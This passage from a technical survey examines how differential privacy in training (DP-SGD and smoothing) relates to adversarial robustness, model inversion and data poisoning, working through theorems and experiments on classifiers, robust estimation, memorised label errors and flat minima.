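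In one experiment, the attacker knew everything in an insurance record except the person's age, saw a positive "high risk" label, and worked out which ages between 0 and 60 fit that label. Without protection, the median range of possible ages was 23.5 years. Smoothing with the most noise tested widened it to 30 years but lowered accuracy from 100% to 84%.

The second experiment compares smoothing and DP-SGD as defences against model inversion. The target is a face recogniser for 1,000 people, and the attacker sees only predicted labels. The attacker makes small changes to a synthetic face, notes when the label changes, and uses this to adjust the face towards a recognisable likeness.

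| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, s = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, s = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| DP-SGD, best high-accuracy setting | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, with more noise | 61.7% | 17% |

Smoothing clearly disrupts this attack with less loss of accuracy. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the DP-SGD models had privacy budgets between about 3 million and 115 million, and the formal guarantee is meaningless at such values. They argue that a stricter budget would mainly have reduced accuracy further. That may well be true for this network, but the experiment does not test a model with meaningful differential privacy.

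Smoothing also helps only while the service controls access to the model. If the hospital publishes the model's weights, an attacker can run the model without the noise.

Even a strict privacy budget might not be the right protection against this attack, because the privacy inequality compares datasets that differ in one record, while a face recogniser usually learns from several photographs of each person. Protecting a whole person requires calculating how much the guarantee weakens when several records change at once. The same calculation applies when an attacker changes the records.

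### Changing several training records

Suppose datasets D and D′ differ in k records. Change the records one at a time, so that each dataset in the chain is a neighbour of the next. Every step multiplies the probability bound by e^ε and adds δ, and after k steps

Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[A(D) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This property is called group privacy. For 10 records at ε = 0.5, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the last term is about 227δ. For 20 records, the factor is about 22,000.

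Group privacy gives a guarantee against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training records to make the trained model err. Suppose the hospital's network, trained on honest data, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of labeling one particular malignant mole benign. With δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker who replaces 10 records can raise that chance to at most about 1.7%. The replacements can be anything, including invented photographs with false labels, so the guarantee isn't limited to a perturbation radius. If the chance is already 1 in 100 with honest data, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

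The probability here is over the randomness of training, so for a single published network the bound limits only the chance that training produces a bad one. To certify a particular prediction, the hospital could train many private networks on the same data and average their scores, since PixelDP's condition also applies with the training set in place of the image. With ε = 0.5, negligible δ and average scores of 0.96 and 0.04, the prediction is safe against three altered records, because e³ × 0.04 is about 0.80, which is below 0.96. With four altered records, the prediction fails the test. If the hospital released all those networks, it would also have to account for the combined privacy loss.

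### Private estimation and contaminated data

Statisticians have studied tampered data since the 1960s, mostly for simpler tasks such as estimating an average. In the standard model, n records come from a well-behaved distribution, and an attacker inspects them all and replaces a fixed share with any values. A single extreme record can move the mean as far as the attacker likes. Kamath (2025) explains in a survey, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, that the median of bell-shaped data moves only about in proportion to the share replaced. The mean is also hard to make private, because no finite amount of noise can hide a record with unlimited influence. Dwork and Lei pointed out this connection between robustness and privacy in 2009.

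Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) prove results in both directions between privacy and robustness in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. The proof that privacy implies robustness needs only group privacy. Suppose a private estimator with ε = 1 and δ = 0 misses the true value by more than some tolerance once in a million runs on clean data. Altering nine records multiplies that probability by at most e⁹, or about 8,100, so an error that large still occurs in at most about 0.8% of runs.

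A robust estimator is not automatically private. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021) gives two reasons. First, privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, whereas robustness results assume that most of the data comes from a reasonable distribution. Second, a private estimator has to be insensitive to ordinary records as well as outliers. The median of 5,001 ones and 5,000 zeros is 1, but changing a single 1 to a 0 makes the median 0, so publishing the median can reveal a person's record.

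Asi and colleagues fix this with a general construction. For each possible answer t, the algorithm counts how many records someone would have to replace before the robust estimator returned t. It then gives t a weight of e^(−ε · count/2) and publishes an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Replacing one record changes each count by at most 1, so each weight and the sum of the weights change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of each answer therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which makes the result ε-differentially private with δ = 0.

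In the example with ones and zeros, the answer 1 has a count of 0 and the answer 0 has a count of 1. At ε = 1, the method publishes 1 with probability 62% and 0 with probability 38%. Replacing one record swaps these probabilities, which is well within the factor of e that privacy allows. The method stays accurate on ordinary data. If moving the median age of 10,000 patients from 47 to 60 would take 1,500 replacements, then at ε = 1 the weight of 60 is e⁻⁷⁵⁰ times the weight of 47.

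For estimates of a single bounded quantity, the two directions together show that the smallest error possible under ε-differential privacy equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest error possible when an attacker may replace a fraction of about log(n)/(nε) of the n records. With n = 10,000 and ε = 1, that is about 9 records. The result applies to estimators whose failure probability shrinks as a power of n.

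### Why the equivalence weakens in high dimension

When the unknown quantity consists of d numbers, the construction must start from an estimator that tolerates a much larger share of altered records, roughly 2d·log(B/a)/(nε), where B is the size of the region that could contain the answer and a is the desired accuracy. With B/a = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, the share is about 9% for d = 100. For d = 1,000, which is still far fewer than the millions of weights a neural network can have, the share is 92%. No estimator can tolerate that, because the altered records would outnumber the genuine ones.

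Some problems have enough structure to avoid this loss. In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024) obtain nearly optimal, polynomial-time private estimators for the mean and covariance of high-dimensional Gaussian data. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a smaller term, estimating the mean in d dimensions to within an error of a takes about d/a² + d/(aε) records. For d = 100, a = 0.1 and ε = 1, that is 10,000 records without privacy and about 1,000 more with it. But they claim an equivalence only for "nice enough" problems, and they discuss others in which the best robust estimator does not lead to the best private one.

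Requiring an efficient algorithm can increase the error further. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a Gaussian mean when its likely location is known in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, privacy adds an error of about d/(εn) with unlimited running time. The paper's polynomial-time method adds a further d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)·n^(3/4)), and the paper gives evidence that no efficient method does much better. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, these terms are 0.01 and about 0.03.

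Robust statistics usually aims to tolerate a constant share of bad records, such as 1%, however large the dataset is. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, show that private estimators can achieve this, but only under very strict conditions. In a dataset of 10,000 records, 1% is 100 records, and at ε = 1 the group privacy factor for 100 records is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The estimator's failure probability on clean data must therefore be below 10⁻⁴³, and δ must be zero or comparably tiny. A typical DP-SGD run has δ near 10⁻⁵. With that δ and ε = 1, the δ term alone exceeds 1 once 13 records are altered, so the guarantee against poisoning disappears.

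### Why neither result covers a DP-SGD classifier under attack

An attacker who alters a test photograph changes no training records, so k is 0 in the group privacy formula. The formula then implies only that the distribution of trained weights stays the same.

PixelDP's argument does not apply either, because it needs fresh noise for each prediction, and DP-SGD adds noise only during training. Once the hospital has published the weights, the network assigns each input a fixed label. If x and x′ get different labels, the probability of x's label drops from 1 at x to 0 at x′, which violates the pixel-level inequality for every ε unless δ = 1.

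Randomness in training cannot replace noise on the input, because the privacy inequality applies separately at x and at x′. Even if the hospital swapped x for x′ in its training set, the probability of the label "malignant" could stay at 99% for x and 1% for x′ without violating DP-SGD's guarantee.

A robustness guarantee requires a limit on the network's sensitivity to its input, or noise at prediction time. A hospital could apply smoothing to a network trained with DP-SGD, but the certified radius would come from the smoothing.

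## Theorems about privately trained classifiers

The privacy inequality guarantees nothing about altered test inputs, but the clipping and noise in DP-SGD might still make particular models more or less robust. Two theoretical studies of simple models reach opposite conclusions. Bu and Zhang (2022) argue in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* that a privately trained linear classifier can be more robust than the most accurate one. Ruichen Xu and Kexin Chen conclude in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* that private training makes a small neural network more vulnerable.

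### Clipping and the position of a linear boundary

Suppose the hospital describes each mole with two numbers. Benign moles follow a Gaussian distribution centred at (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate. Malignant moles follow a Gaussian centred at (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each coordinate. The two classes are equally common. Bu and Zhang analyse data of this kind in d dimensions, where the class centres have every coordinate equal to −μ or μ, the narrow class has standard deviation τ, and the wide class has standard deviation Kτ. The example matches their illustrations, with d = 2, μ = 1, τ = 0.2 and K = 4.

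The classifier adds the coordinates and an intercept b, and predicts "malignant" if the total is positive. Because the data is symmetric, equal weights are best with or without an attack, so Bu and Zhang fix every weight at 1 and train only b.

The most harmful ℓ∞ attack of size r moves every coordinate by r towards the other class. The robust error is then

½ · Φ((b − d(μ − r)) / (√d·τ)) + ½ · Φ((−b − d(μ − r)) / (K·√d·τ)),

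where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The first term counts benign moles that end up on the malignant side, and the second counts the reverse. In the example, this becomes

½ · Φ((b − 2(1 − r)) / 0.283) + ½ · Φ((−b − 2(1 − r)) / 1.131).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best intercept, b_r, for each radius r. It is 1.094 without an attack, 0.997 at r = 0.075 and 0.696 at r = 0.3.

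| Intercept | Ordinary error | Error at r = 0.075 | Error at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.094 (b₀, the most accurate) | 0.19% | 0.42% | 7.7% |
| 0.997 (best at r = 0.075) | 0.21% | 0.36% | 4.7% |
| 0.696 (best at r = 0.3) | 0.43% | 0.61% | 1.9% |

The most accurate classifier puts its boundary close to the benign moles because they are tightly clustered. An attack of size 0.3 then pushes 14% of them across the boundary. A lower intercept moves the boundary away from the benign moles but misclassifies more malignant ones. This trade-off exists only because the classes differ in spread. If K were 1, an intercept of 0 would be best at every radius below μ.

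By Bu and Zhang's Theorem 2, for any intercept below b₀ there is a radius at which no linear classifier has a lower robust error than the one with that intercept. This is because the optimal intercept b_r falls continuously from b₀ towards −∞ as the radius r grows, so it passes through every value below b₀. The proof doesn't involve privacy, and the theorem would also hold for an intercept picked by hand. The intercept determines the radius, which may not be one that anyone cares about. For example, an intercept of 0 is optimal at r ≈ 0.76, where even the best classifier gets 19% of moles wrong.

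Theorem 3 starts from a chosen radius instead. If

(K² + 1)/(2K) · r < |μ − r| + |μ|,

then every intercept strictly between b_r and b₀ has a lower robust error at that radius than b₀ does. Any intercept with better ordinary accuracy than such a classifier has worse robust accuracy. In the example, the condition allows any r below 0.64. The lower limit on the intercept matters too. At r = 0.075, the intercept 0.696 lies below b_r, and its robust error of 0.61% is worse than the 0.42% of the most accurate classifier. Both theorems also hold for ℓ₂ attacks if r/√d replaces r.

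The theorems apply to DP-SGD only if it produces an intercept below b₀, and Bu and Zhang argue that clipping can make it do so. During training, each malignant example raises the intercept and each benign example lowers it. In ordinary training, they argue, the malignant class has larger gradients at b_r because it contains more hard cases, so the intercept rises towards b₀. With a very small clipping norm C, every gradient has the same length after clipping, so hard cases have no more influence than easy ones. The effects of the two classes then balance, and training can stay at b_r. In a simulation with 10,000 points, ε = 15 and δ = 10⁻⁴, DP-SGD reached an intercept close to the best one for r = 0.075.

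This balance is weaker evidence than it appears. If all clipped gradients have the same length and the classes are equally common, the pulls cancel at every intercept, not just at b_r. Clipping removes the pull towards b₀ without adding one towards b_r. The final intercept can then depend on its starting value, how long training runs and how many gradients are too short to be clipped.

The loss function also affects the intercept. The intercept b₀ minimises the number of mistakes, whereas training minimises a smooth substitute for that number. With the logistic loss and both weights fixed at 1, the average loss in the example is lowest at an intercept of about 0.19. Ordinary training would therefore end far below b₀ even without clipping.

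Bu and Zhang also set the privacy noise to zero in this argument, reasoning that it adds variance to the gradient without changing its mean. So the benefit they derive comes from clipping, which provides no differential privacy without noise. Their model also learns only its intercept and keeps its weights fixed, so noise could not turn the weight vector away from the useful direction, as it did in the earlier worked example.

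### Noise and weight growth in a two-layer network

Xu and Chen let training change many weights, and they keep the noise in the analysis. Each input in their model consists of two patches of d numbers each. One patch contains a feature, a fixed vector u that identifies the class. The other contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ, which carries no information about the class. Each class has a common feature and a rare one.

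The network has M filters for each class. Each filter takes the dot product of its weight vector with each patch, and a ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A class's score is the sum of these outputs over both patches, averaged over the class's filters. The filters are trained with DP-SGD.

The central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, ‖u‖/ν, where ‖u‖ is the length of the feature and ν is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. For a batch of B records, ν = σC/B. At ν = 0.1, features of length 4 and 0.5 have ratios of 40 and 5.

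The bound on the ordinary test loss has three parts. The first shrinks as training proceeds, and the second shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. The third accounts for the loss added by privacy. It is inversely proportional to the feature-to-noise ratio, to the share of records that contain the feature, and to C/(‖u‖ + ρ√d), which estimates how much of a record's gradient remains after clipping. Weak and rare features therefore have the loosest bounds.

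Theorem 3.7 adds the effect of an attack of size r in the ℓp norm. With high probability, the loss under attack is at most the bound on ordinary loss plus a constant times

[ T·C/M + √(Td)·ν/M + √d·s₀ ] · r · d^(1−1/p),

where T is the number of training steps and s₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. The square bracket limits the length of the filters' weight vectors, and with it their input sensitivity.

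- **T·C/M** allows for movement caused by the data. Clipping limits each step to a distance proportional to C, and T steps in the same direction would move the weights T times as far.
- **√(Td)·ν/M** allows for the privacy noise. One step's noise has a length of about √d·ν. Independent steps partly cancel, so their total grows with √T instead of T.
- **√d·s₀** is the typical length of a filter's random initial weights.
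- **r·d^(1−1/p)** converts the perturbation radius into an ℓ₂ length. The conversion is loose: for an ℓ₂ attack the factor could be 1, but the formula gives √d.

The proof multiplies the first two terms by the learning rate η, which the final statement absorbs into the constant. At a fixed privacy budget, σ must grow roughly with √T, so the noise term also grows in proportion to T.

Xu and Chen infer that privacy noise makes the network more vulnerable. The theorem does not prove this, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same or falls. For example, the bound on a network's loss under attack could rise from 2 to 3 while the actual loss drops from 1.5 to 1.

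The theorem also does not show that the bound is higher for private training than for ordinary training. Without clipping, the same argument would replace C in the clipping term with the largest possible gradient length, so clipping reduces that term whenever it has any effect. The noise may add little. With σ = 1, B = 256, T = 1,000 and d = 784, the noise term is only about 0.35% of the clipping term. However, the clipping term describes a worst case in which every step points the same way, while the noise term describes typical growth, so their actual contributions to weight length could be much closer.

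Longer weights do not necessarily make decisions easier to overturn, either. As with the linear classifier earlier, doubling every weight in this network doubles the scores and the weights' length but leaves robust accuracy unchanged. To show that noise reduces robust accuracy, a theorem would have to compare the growth in sensitivity with the growth in the margin.

Xu and Chen prove one lower bound on the expected ordinary loss, and one of its terms grows with the square of ν. The same bound applies to the loss under attack, which is never smaller than the ordinary loss because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Enough noise can therefore raise the loss under attack by making the network worse at its task. The bound does not show whether noise also increases the additional loss an attacker can cause.

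### What the experiments vary

Xu and Chen test the effect of noise using 450 synthetic training inputs, made up of patches of 100 numbers each. The common and rare features have lengths of 4 and 2 in one class, and 1.5 and 0.5 in the other. The network has 32 filters per class and trains for 20 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128. The ordinary loss generally rises with the noise level, most for the weaker features. The loss under PGD with a radius of 0.02 (the norm is not stated) also rises for some of the four groups.

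This agrees with their account of feature learning. But the ordinary loss rises too, so a higher loss under attack doesn't necessarily mean that correct predictions have become easier to overturn. Measuring robust accuracy only on inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack would separate the two effects.

Their experiments on real images instead vary how much of the image the object occupies. They add padding around MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then shrink the result to the original size. They treat the object as the feature and the background as noise, and attack with PGD at a radius of 4/255, a common choice for ℓ∞ attacks.

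| Padding ratio | 0% | 26% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary accuracy | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| MNIST, robust accuracy | 95% | 89% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy | 58% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Robust accuracy on MNIST falls sharply, but every network in the table has the same privacy budget, ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so the table shows the effect of feature size rather than privacy. An ordinary network might also become less robust when digits shrink, since an attacker can still change every pixel while fewer pixels carry the digit. Without a non-private row, the table cannot show how much of the fall comes from DP-SGD. A vision transformer, a different type of network, shows a similar pattern on MNIST. Its robust accuracy falls from 78% to 20% as padding rises from 0% to 75%, while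 its ordinary accuracy drops only from 93% to 91%.

In another experiment at ε = 3, Xu and Chen vary the number of training images of the digit 5 and keep 3,000 of every other digit. With 100 images, the network recognises 71% of fives without an attack and 60% under attack. With 500 images, it recognises 93% and 83%, and with 3,000 both figures are 97%. The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy disappears at 3,000 images, although the privacy budget stays the same. This fits the theory's prediction about rare features, but again does not isolate the effect of privacy.

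Their remaining tests measure only ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether robustness changes with it. Networks pre-trained on upright images do worse after private fine-tuning on rotated ones. For one architecture, accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 91% to 37% at a rotation of 67.5 degrees. Freezing the least important weights during private training raises MNIST accuracy from 95.1% to 96.7% at ε = 1.

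### When noise helps a network learn

Privacy noise does not always make a two-layer network less accurate. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses data much like Xu and Chen's, with one signal patch and one noise patch. The training method adds noise to the full gradient at every step but does not clip.

The result depends on an activation function that is nearly flat just above zero and becomes steep beyond a threshold. In ordinary training, the filters memorise the large noise patches of individual records. Their response to the weaker signal stays in the flat region, where gradients are tiny, so they hardly learn it. In noisy training, the added random noise pushes some filters' responses past the threshold, and those filters then learn the signal quickly. Shi and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, ordinary training eventually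 produces a classifier that fits the training data but has a test error of at least 11%, whereas noisy training, if stopped early, produces one with a test error of at most 1%.

The simulation has 1,000 training inputs, patches of 2,000 numbers and a signal of length 1. When the data noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, noisy and ordinary training both reach nearly 100% accuracy. At 0.3, noisy training reaches 100% and ordinary training 95%. At 0.5, noisy training reaches 95% and ordinary training 75%.

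Shi and colleagues note that these settings are milder than their theorems require. With 1,000 records, the theorems require patches of far more than a million numbers, while the simulation uses 2,000. The theorems also restrict the strength of the signal. For the simplest activation function allowed, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits that depend only on the number of records require noise patches between about 10 and 32 times as long as the signal. In the simulation, the patches are about 4.5, 13 and 22 times as long, so the first case, in which noisy training has no advantage, falls outside that range. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods perform similarly when the signal is much weaker or stronger. They also cite 2025 work by Ding and colleagues, which found that private training generally needs a stronger signal than ordinary training.

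The privacy guarantee in this analysis is narrower than DP-SGD's. Without clipping, only the assumed distribution of the data limits the length of a record's gradient, and an unusual record could exceed that limit.

Shi and colleagues say that noisy training gives stronger "noise robustness", but they mean tolerance of random noise in the data and do not consider an attacker. Learning the signal better might increase the distance to the decision boundary, but the training noise also adds random components to the weights, which an attacker could exploit. Xu and Chen treat the result from Shi and colleagues as complementary to their own, which they say covers moderate rather than very high dimensions.

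### Why the two conclusions can both hold

Bu and Zhang's argument and Xu and Chen's theorem do not contradict each other, because they isolate different parts of DP-SGD in different models.

| | Bu and Zhang | Xu and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What training can change | One intercept | All filters in the first layer |
| Source of the effect | Clipping, with noise set to zero | Noise and clipping, through weight length |
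| Key assumption about data | One class more spread out than the other | Separate patches for feature and noise |
| Result under attack | Exact robust error for a given intercept | Upper bound on loss |

Xu and Chen do not dispute the earlier result, but they describe it as an analysis of linear classifiers and note that the assumptions of such analyses do not readily extend to neural networks. Bu and Zhang likewise expect difficulty in analysing a model in which every parameter is trainable.

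*Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022) considers clipping and noise together in adversarial training of a linear classifier on two perfectly separable classes. Noise increases the expected length of the weight vector, and clipping limits it. Private training increases the gap between loss under attack and ordinary loss by a term that grows with the dimension of the data. This supports the concern about noise in high dimensions and suggests why a model with one trainable intercept would avoid the problem.

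In a real DP-SGD run, the balance between the two effects also depends on settings outside the privacy budget. With the learning rate restored and ν written as σC/B, the first two terms in Xu and Chen's bracket become

ηC · (T + σ√(Td)/B) / M.

The privacy budget does not depend on ηC, so two hospitals could train with identical budgets and have bounds on weight growth that differ by a factor of ten. Bu and Zhang's argument also depends on C, because gradients shorter than C keep their original lengths and the two classes may no longer balance. In their experiments on neural networks, changing C and η at a fixed budget can turn a fairly robust model into one with almost no robust accuracy.

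## Two indirect routes: less memorisation and tolerance of parameter noise

Private training might improve robustness indirectly in two ways. It limits what a network can memorise about a single record, and memorised mistakes are one source of adversarial examples. It also adds noise at every step, and a network that performs well despite noise in its weights may be less sensitive to changes in its input.

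### How memorised label errors create adversarial examples

Suppose a clerk at the hospital labels a photograph of a benign mole "malignant", and the network trains until it reproduces every label, including the wrong one. An attacker can then alter a similar photograph of a benign mole until it matches the mislabelled one, and the network will call it malignant.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that a few such errors can make every input vulnerable. Their theorem assumes that the data forms small clusters, each containing only one true class. If there are ten equally likely clusters, each no wider than the perturbation radius r, and 1% of labels are flipped at random, a training record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in a given cluster with a flipped label. With 7,000 records, the chance that a given cluster has no mislabelled record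 is below 0.1%, so the chance that every cluster has at least one is above 99%. Any classifier that fits all the labels is then wrong at those mislabelled records. Every possible input lies within r of one, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. Its ordinary error can still be zero if it is wrong only at those points.

To test this, Sanyal and colleagues took one 0 and one 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training images by adding Gaussian noise to one or the other. They flipped a share of the labels, trained a small network and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD within an ℓ∞ radius of 64/255. With little pixel noise, the images in each class were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its ordinary and robust error both stayed low. With more pixel noise, the network fitted all the wrong labels. At a noise variance of 1, ordinary error stayed near zero over a range of flip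 rates while robust error rose steeply.

The adversarial examples also appeared where the theory predicts. In the network's last hidden layer, altered zeros that the network classified as ones lay mostly near training zeros mislabelled as ones. After 20 iterations, when the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong labels, it had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160.

### Which errors do the most harm

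Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, remove the assumption about clusters. They prove that, for any data in a bounded region, a classifier that fits randomly flipped labels has a robust error of at least 25% if the training set is large enough. The required size grows with the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover the data. They roughly estimate that MNIST at r = 0.2 in ℓ∞ would require 10⁷⁸⁴ records, but networks trained on only 50,000 digits show the effect.

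A better proof would not close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show that when data is spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit exponentially many noisy records and remain robust. Its errors are isolated points, far from almost every input. Closing the gap therefore requires assuming that real networks surround memorised errors with larger regions of wrong answers. In one illustration, the data lies on a line, and the wrong region around each mislabelled point widens just above the line. An attacker can push many correctly classified neighbours upwards into that region.

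The type of label error also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar benchmark with 100 classes) in which three people had labelled each image. The majority label was wrong for about 9% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100. They trained networks to fit these labels, the original labels, or labels with the same share of uniformly random errors. They then attacked the networks with PGD in ℓ∞. On both datasets, human errors reduced robustness less than random errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

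Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby for an attacker to exploit. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did have higher memorisation scores, meaning that a model's performance on these images depended more on whether it had trained on them.

### How much of this vulnerability privacy could remove

Differential privacy limits memorisation of the clerk's error. Suppose a network trained with another record in its place would classify the benign photograph as malignant 1% of the time. Training on the mislabelled record can raise that rate to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3, ignoring δ. At ε = 8 the bound exceeds 100%, so the network may memorise the error completely. The limit also weakens if several similar photographs have the same wrong label. With five of them, group privacy allows complete memorisation even at ε = 1.

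However, removing the memorised error may not make the photograph safe. If a network that never saw the clerk's record would still err somewhere within r of the photograph 90% of the time, privacy does not lower that figure. As with the robust generalisation gap, privacy limits only the difference that training on the record makes. Sanyal and colleagues prove that fitting every wrong label causes vulnerability, but not that leaving those labels unfitted prevents it.

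Sanyal and colleagues conclude that removing label noise is not enough to make a network robust. On simple two-dimensional data with correct labels, their networks learned simpler boundaries than a nearest-neighbour classifier did, and those boundaries passed closer to the data. They also trained a network on CIFAR-100's 100 detailed classes and then combined its scores into broader categories. It had a lower robust error at every radius tested than a network trained directly on the broad categories. Both networks were trained on the same photographs, so the difference came from the classes they learned to distinguish.

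The CIFAR-10 result suggests that memorising human errors barely reduces robustness, so using privacy to prevent that memorisation may improve robustness only slightly in practice. The gain could be larger for a dataset with many random errors, but neither study measures it by training a network with differential privacy.

Adversarial training also reduces memorisation, but only modestly. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training digits. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training digits, 994 of which had randomised labels. Randomising 15% of the 60,000 labels makes about 8,000 of them wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven-eighths of the wrong labels.

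A network that avoids memorising errors may also fail to learn rare but correct examples, because the two can look the same. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with an ℓ₂ radius of 1 reduced ordinary test accuracy from 95% to 82%. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of such losses to the network no longer fitting unusual training images and therefore misclassifying similar test images. The privacy inequality also applies equally to a clerk's mistake and to a hospital's only photograph of a rare melanoma.

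### An input change as a weight change

The argument from noise is that DP-SGD would have trouble settling on weights where small changes greatly increase the loss, so it might favour weights where small changes have little effect on it. This supports a conclusion about robustness only if there is a connection between changing the weights and changing the input.

The first layer of a network provides an exact one. Let W be its weight matrix, so that the layer computes Wx, and let an attacker add v to the input. Define

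ΔW = W v xᵀ / ‖x‖².

Since xᵀx = ‖x‖²,

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + Wv · (xᵀx)/‖x‖² = W(x + v).

The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so changing the input by v has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by ΔW. (In a convolutional layer, which reuses weights across the image, training may not be able to produce ΔW.) The size of ΔW relative to W is at most ‖v‖/‖x‖. If the image has length 10 and the attacker's change has length 1, ΔW is at most a tenth the size of W. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal version of this identity for linear models.

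If the loss at x stayed low for every weight change of that length, no input change of length 1 could do much harm. But tolerance of random noise is a much weaker property. For small changes, the rise in loss is approximately the sum, over all weights, of each weight's gradient times its change. In a random change, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the typical effect is smaller than that of the worst change of the same length by a factor equal to the square root of the number of weights. A first layer with 784 inputs and 100 units has 78,400 weights, so the factor is 280. If random noise typically changes the loss by 0.01, the worst change of the same length could raise it by about 2.8.

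The attacker can often choose that worst direction. For a single input, the gradient with respect to W is g xᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The attacker's ΔW already has the factor xᵀ, so the attacker only has to make Wv point along g. This is possible whenever the rows of W are linearly independent, although the required length of v depends on W.

Training also uses the average loss over many records, while an attacker picks a different ΔW for each input. The ΔW that ruins the prediction at x changes the first layer's output at another input x′ by Wv · (xᵀx′)/‖x‖², which is zero if the two inputs are perpendicular. A weight change can therefore ruin the prediction for one photograph while barely changing the average loss.

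### What studies of flat minima found

A flat minimum is a set of weights at which the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness in CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all trained with some form of adversarial training. They randomly changed each layer's weights by up to half the length of that layer's weight vector and recorded the average rise in the loss under PGD at r = 8/255 in ℓ∞. This rise correlated at 0.85 with the loss under attack on test images, so flatter networks were generally more robust.

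The table shows robust error under AutoAttack for four of their methods. Entropy-SGD is a training method designed to find flat regions, and MiSH is an alternative to the ReLU.

| Method | Robust error | Rise in loss under random weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 |
| Adversarial training with Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 0.28 |
| Adversarial training with MiSH | 59.8% | 1.56 |
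| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 |

The relationship between flatness and robustness has exceptions. The network with MiSH was less flat than the standard one but slightly more robust. The correlation was only 0.54 for weight changes chosen to do the most damage. Stutz and colleagues had to limit these changes to 0.075% of the length of each layer's weights, which illustrates how much more harmful a chosen direction is than a random one.

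DP-SGD normally trains on unaltered inputs, so the flatness of the ordinary loss is more relevant to private training. That flatness had a correlation of only 0.27 with the loss under attack. Even if DP-SGD finds flat regions of the ordinary loss, this is weak evidence that its networks will resist attack.

A network's loss can also become flatter without any change in what the network computes. When Stutz and colleagues doubled the convolutional weights of one network, the largest curvature of its loss fell from 1,990 to 505. Normalisation in the following layers cancelled the scaling, so robustness did not change. Noise of a fixed size disturbs large weights proportionally less, so a network could come to tolerate it just because its weights grew. Stutz and colleagues' measure of flatness avoids this problem by scaling each weight change to the size of the layer's weights.

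Flatness can even accompany a successful attack. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, then followed each step of a ten-step PGD attack at r = 8/255 in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the loss became more sensitive to the last layer's weights until about the third step. Sensitivity then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising, as the attack reached a flat region where the network confidently misclassified the images.

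The reason is that the formula for the last layer's curvature contains the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability the network assigns to each class. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network gives each class 50% and 0.002 when it gives one class 99.9%, whether or not that class is correct. Adversarial training moved the flat regions further from the original images, but stronger attacks still reached them, except in the networks trained at the largest radii.

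Walter and colleagues (2025) prove that flatness at an input limits how much the loss can rise nearby. The proof also requires a limit on the input sensitivity of the layers before the last one, and the guaranteed radius shrinks as that sensitivity grows. Tolerance of weight noise in the last layer does not establish this limit, and the earlier argument from a privacy guarantee lacked much the same premise. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that flatness can guarantee robustness only within a local radius, because a useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere between classes.

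### Noise tolerance makes private training more accurate

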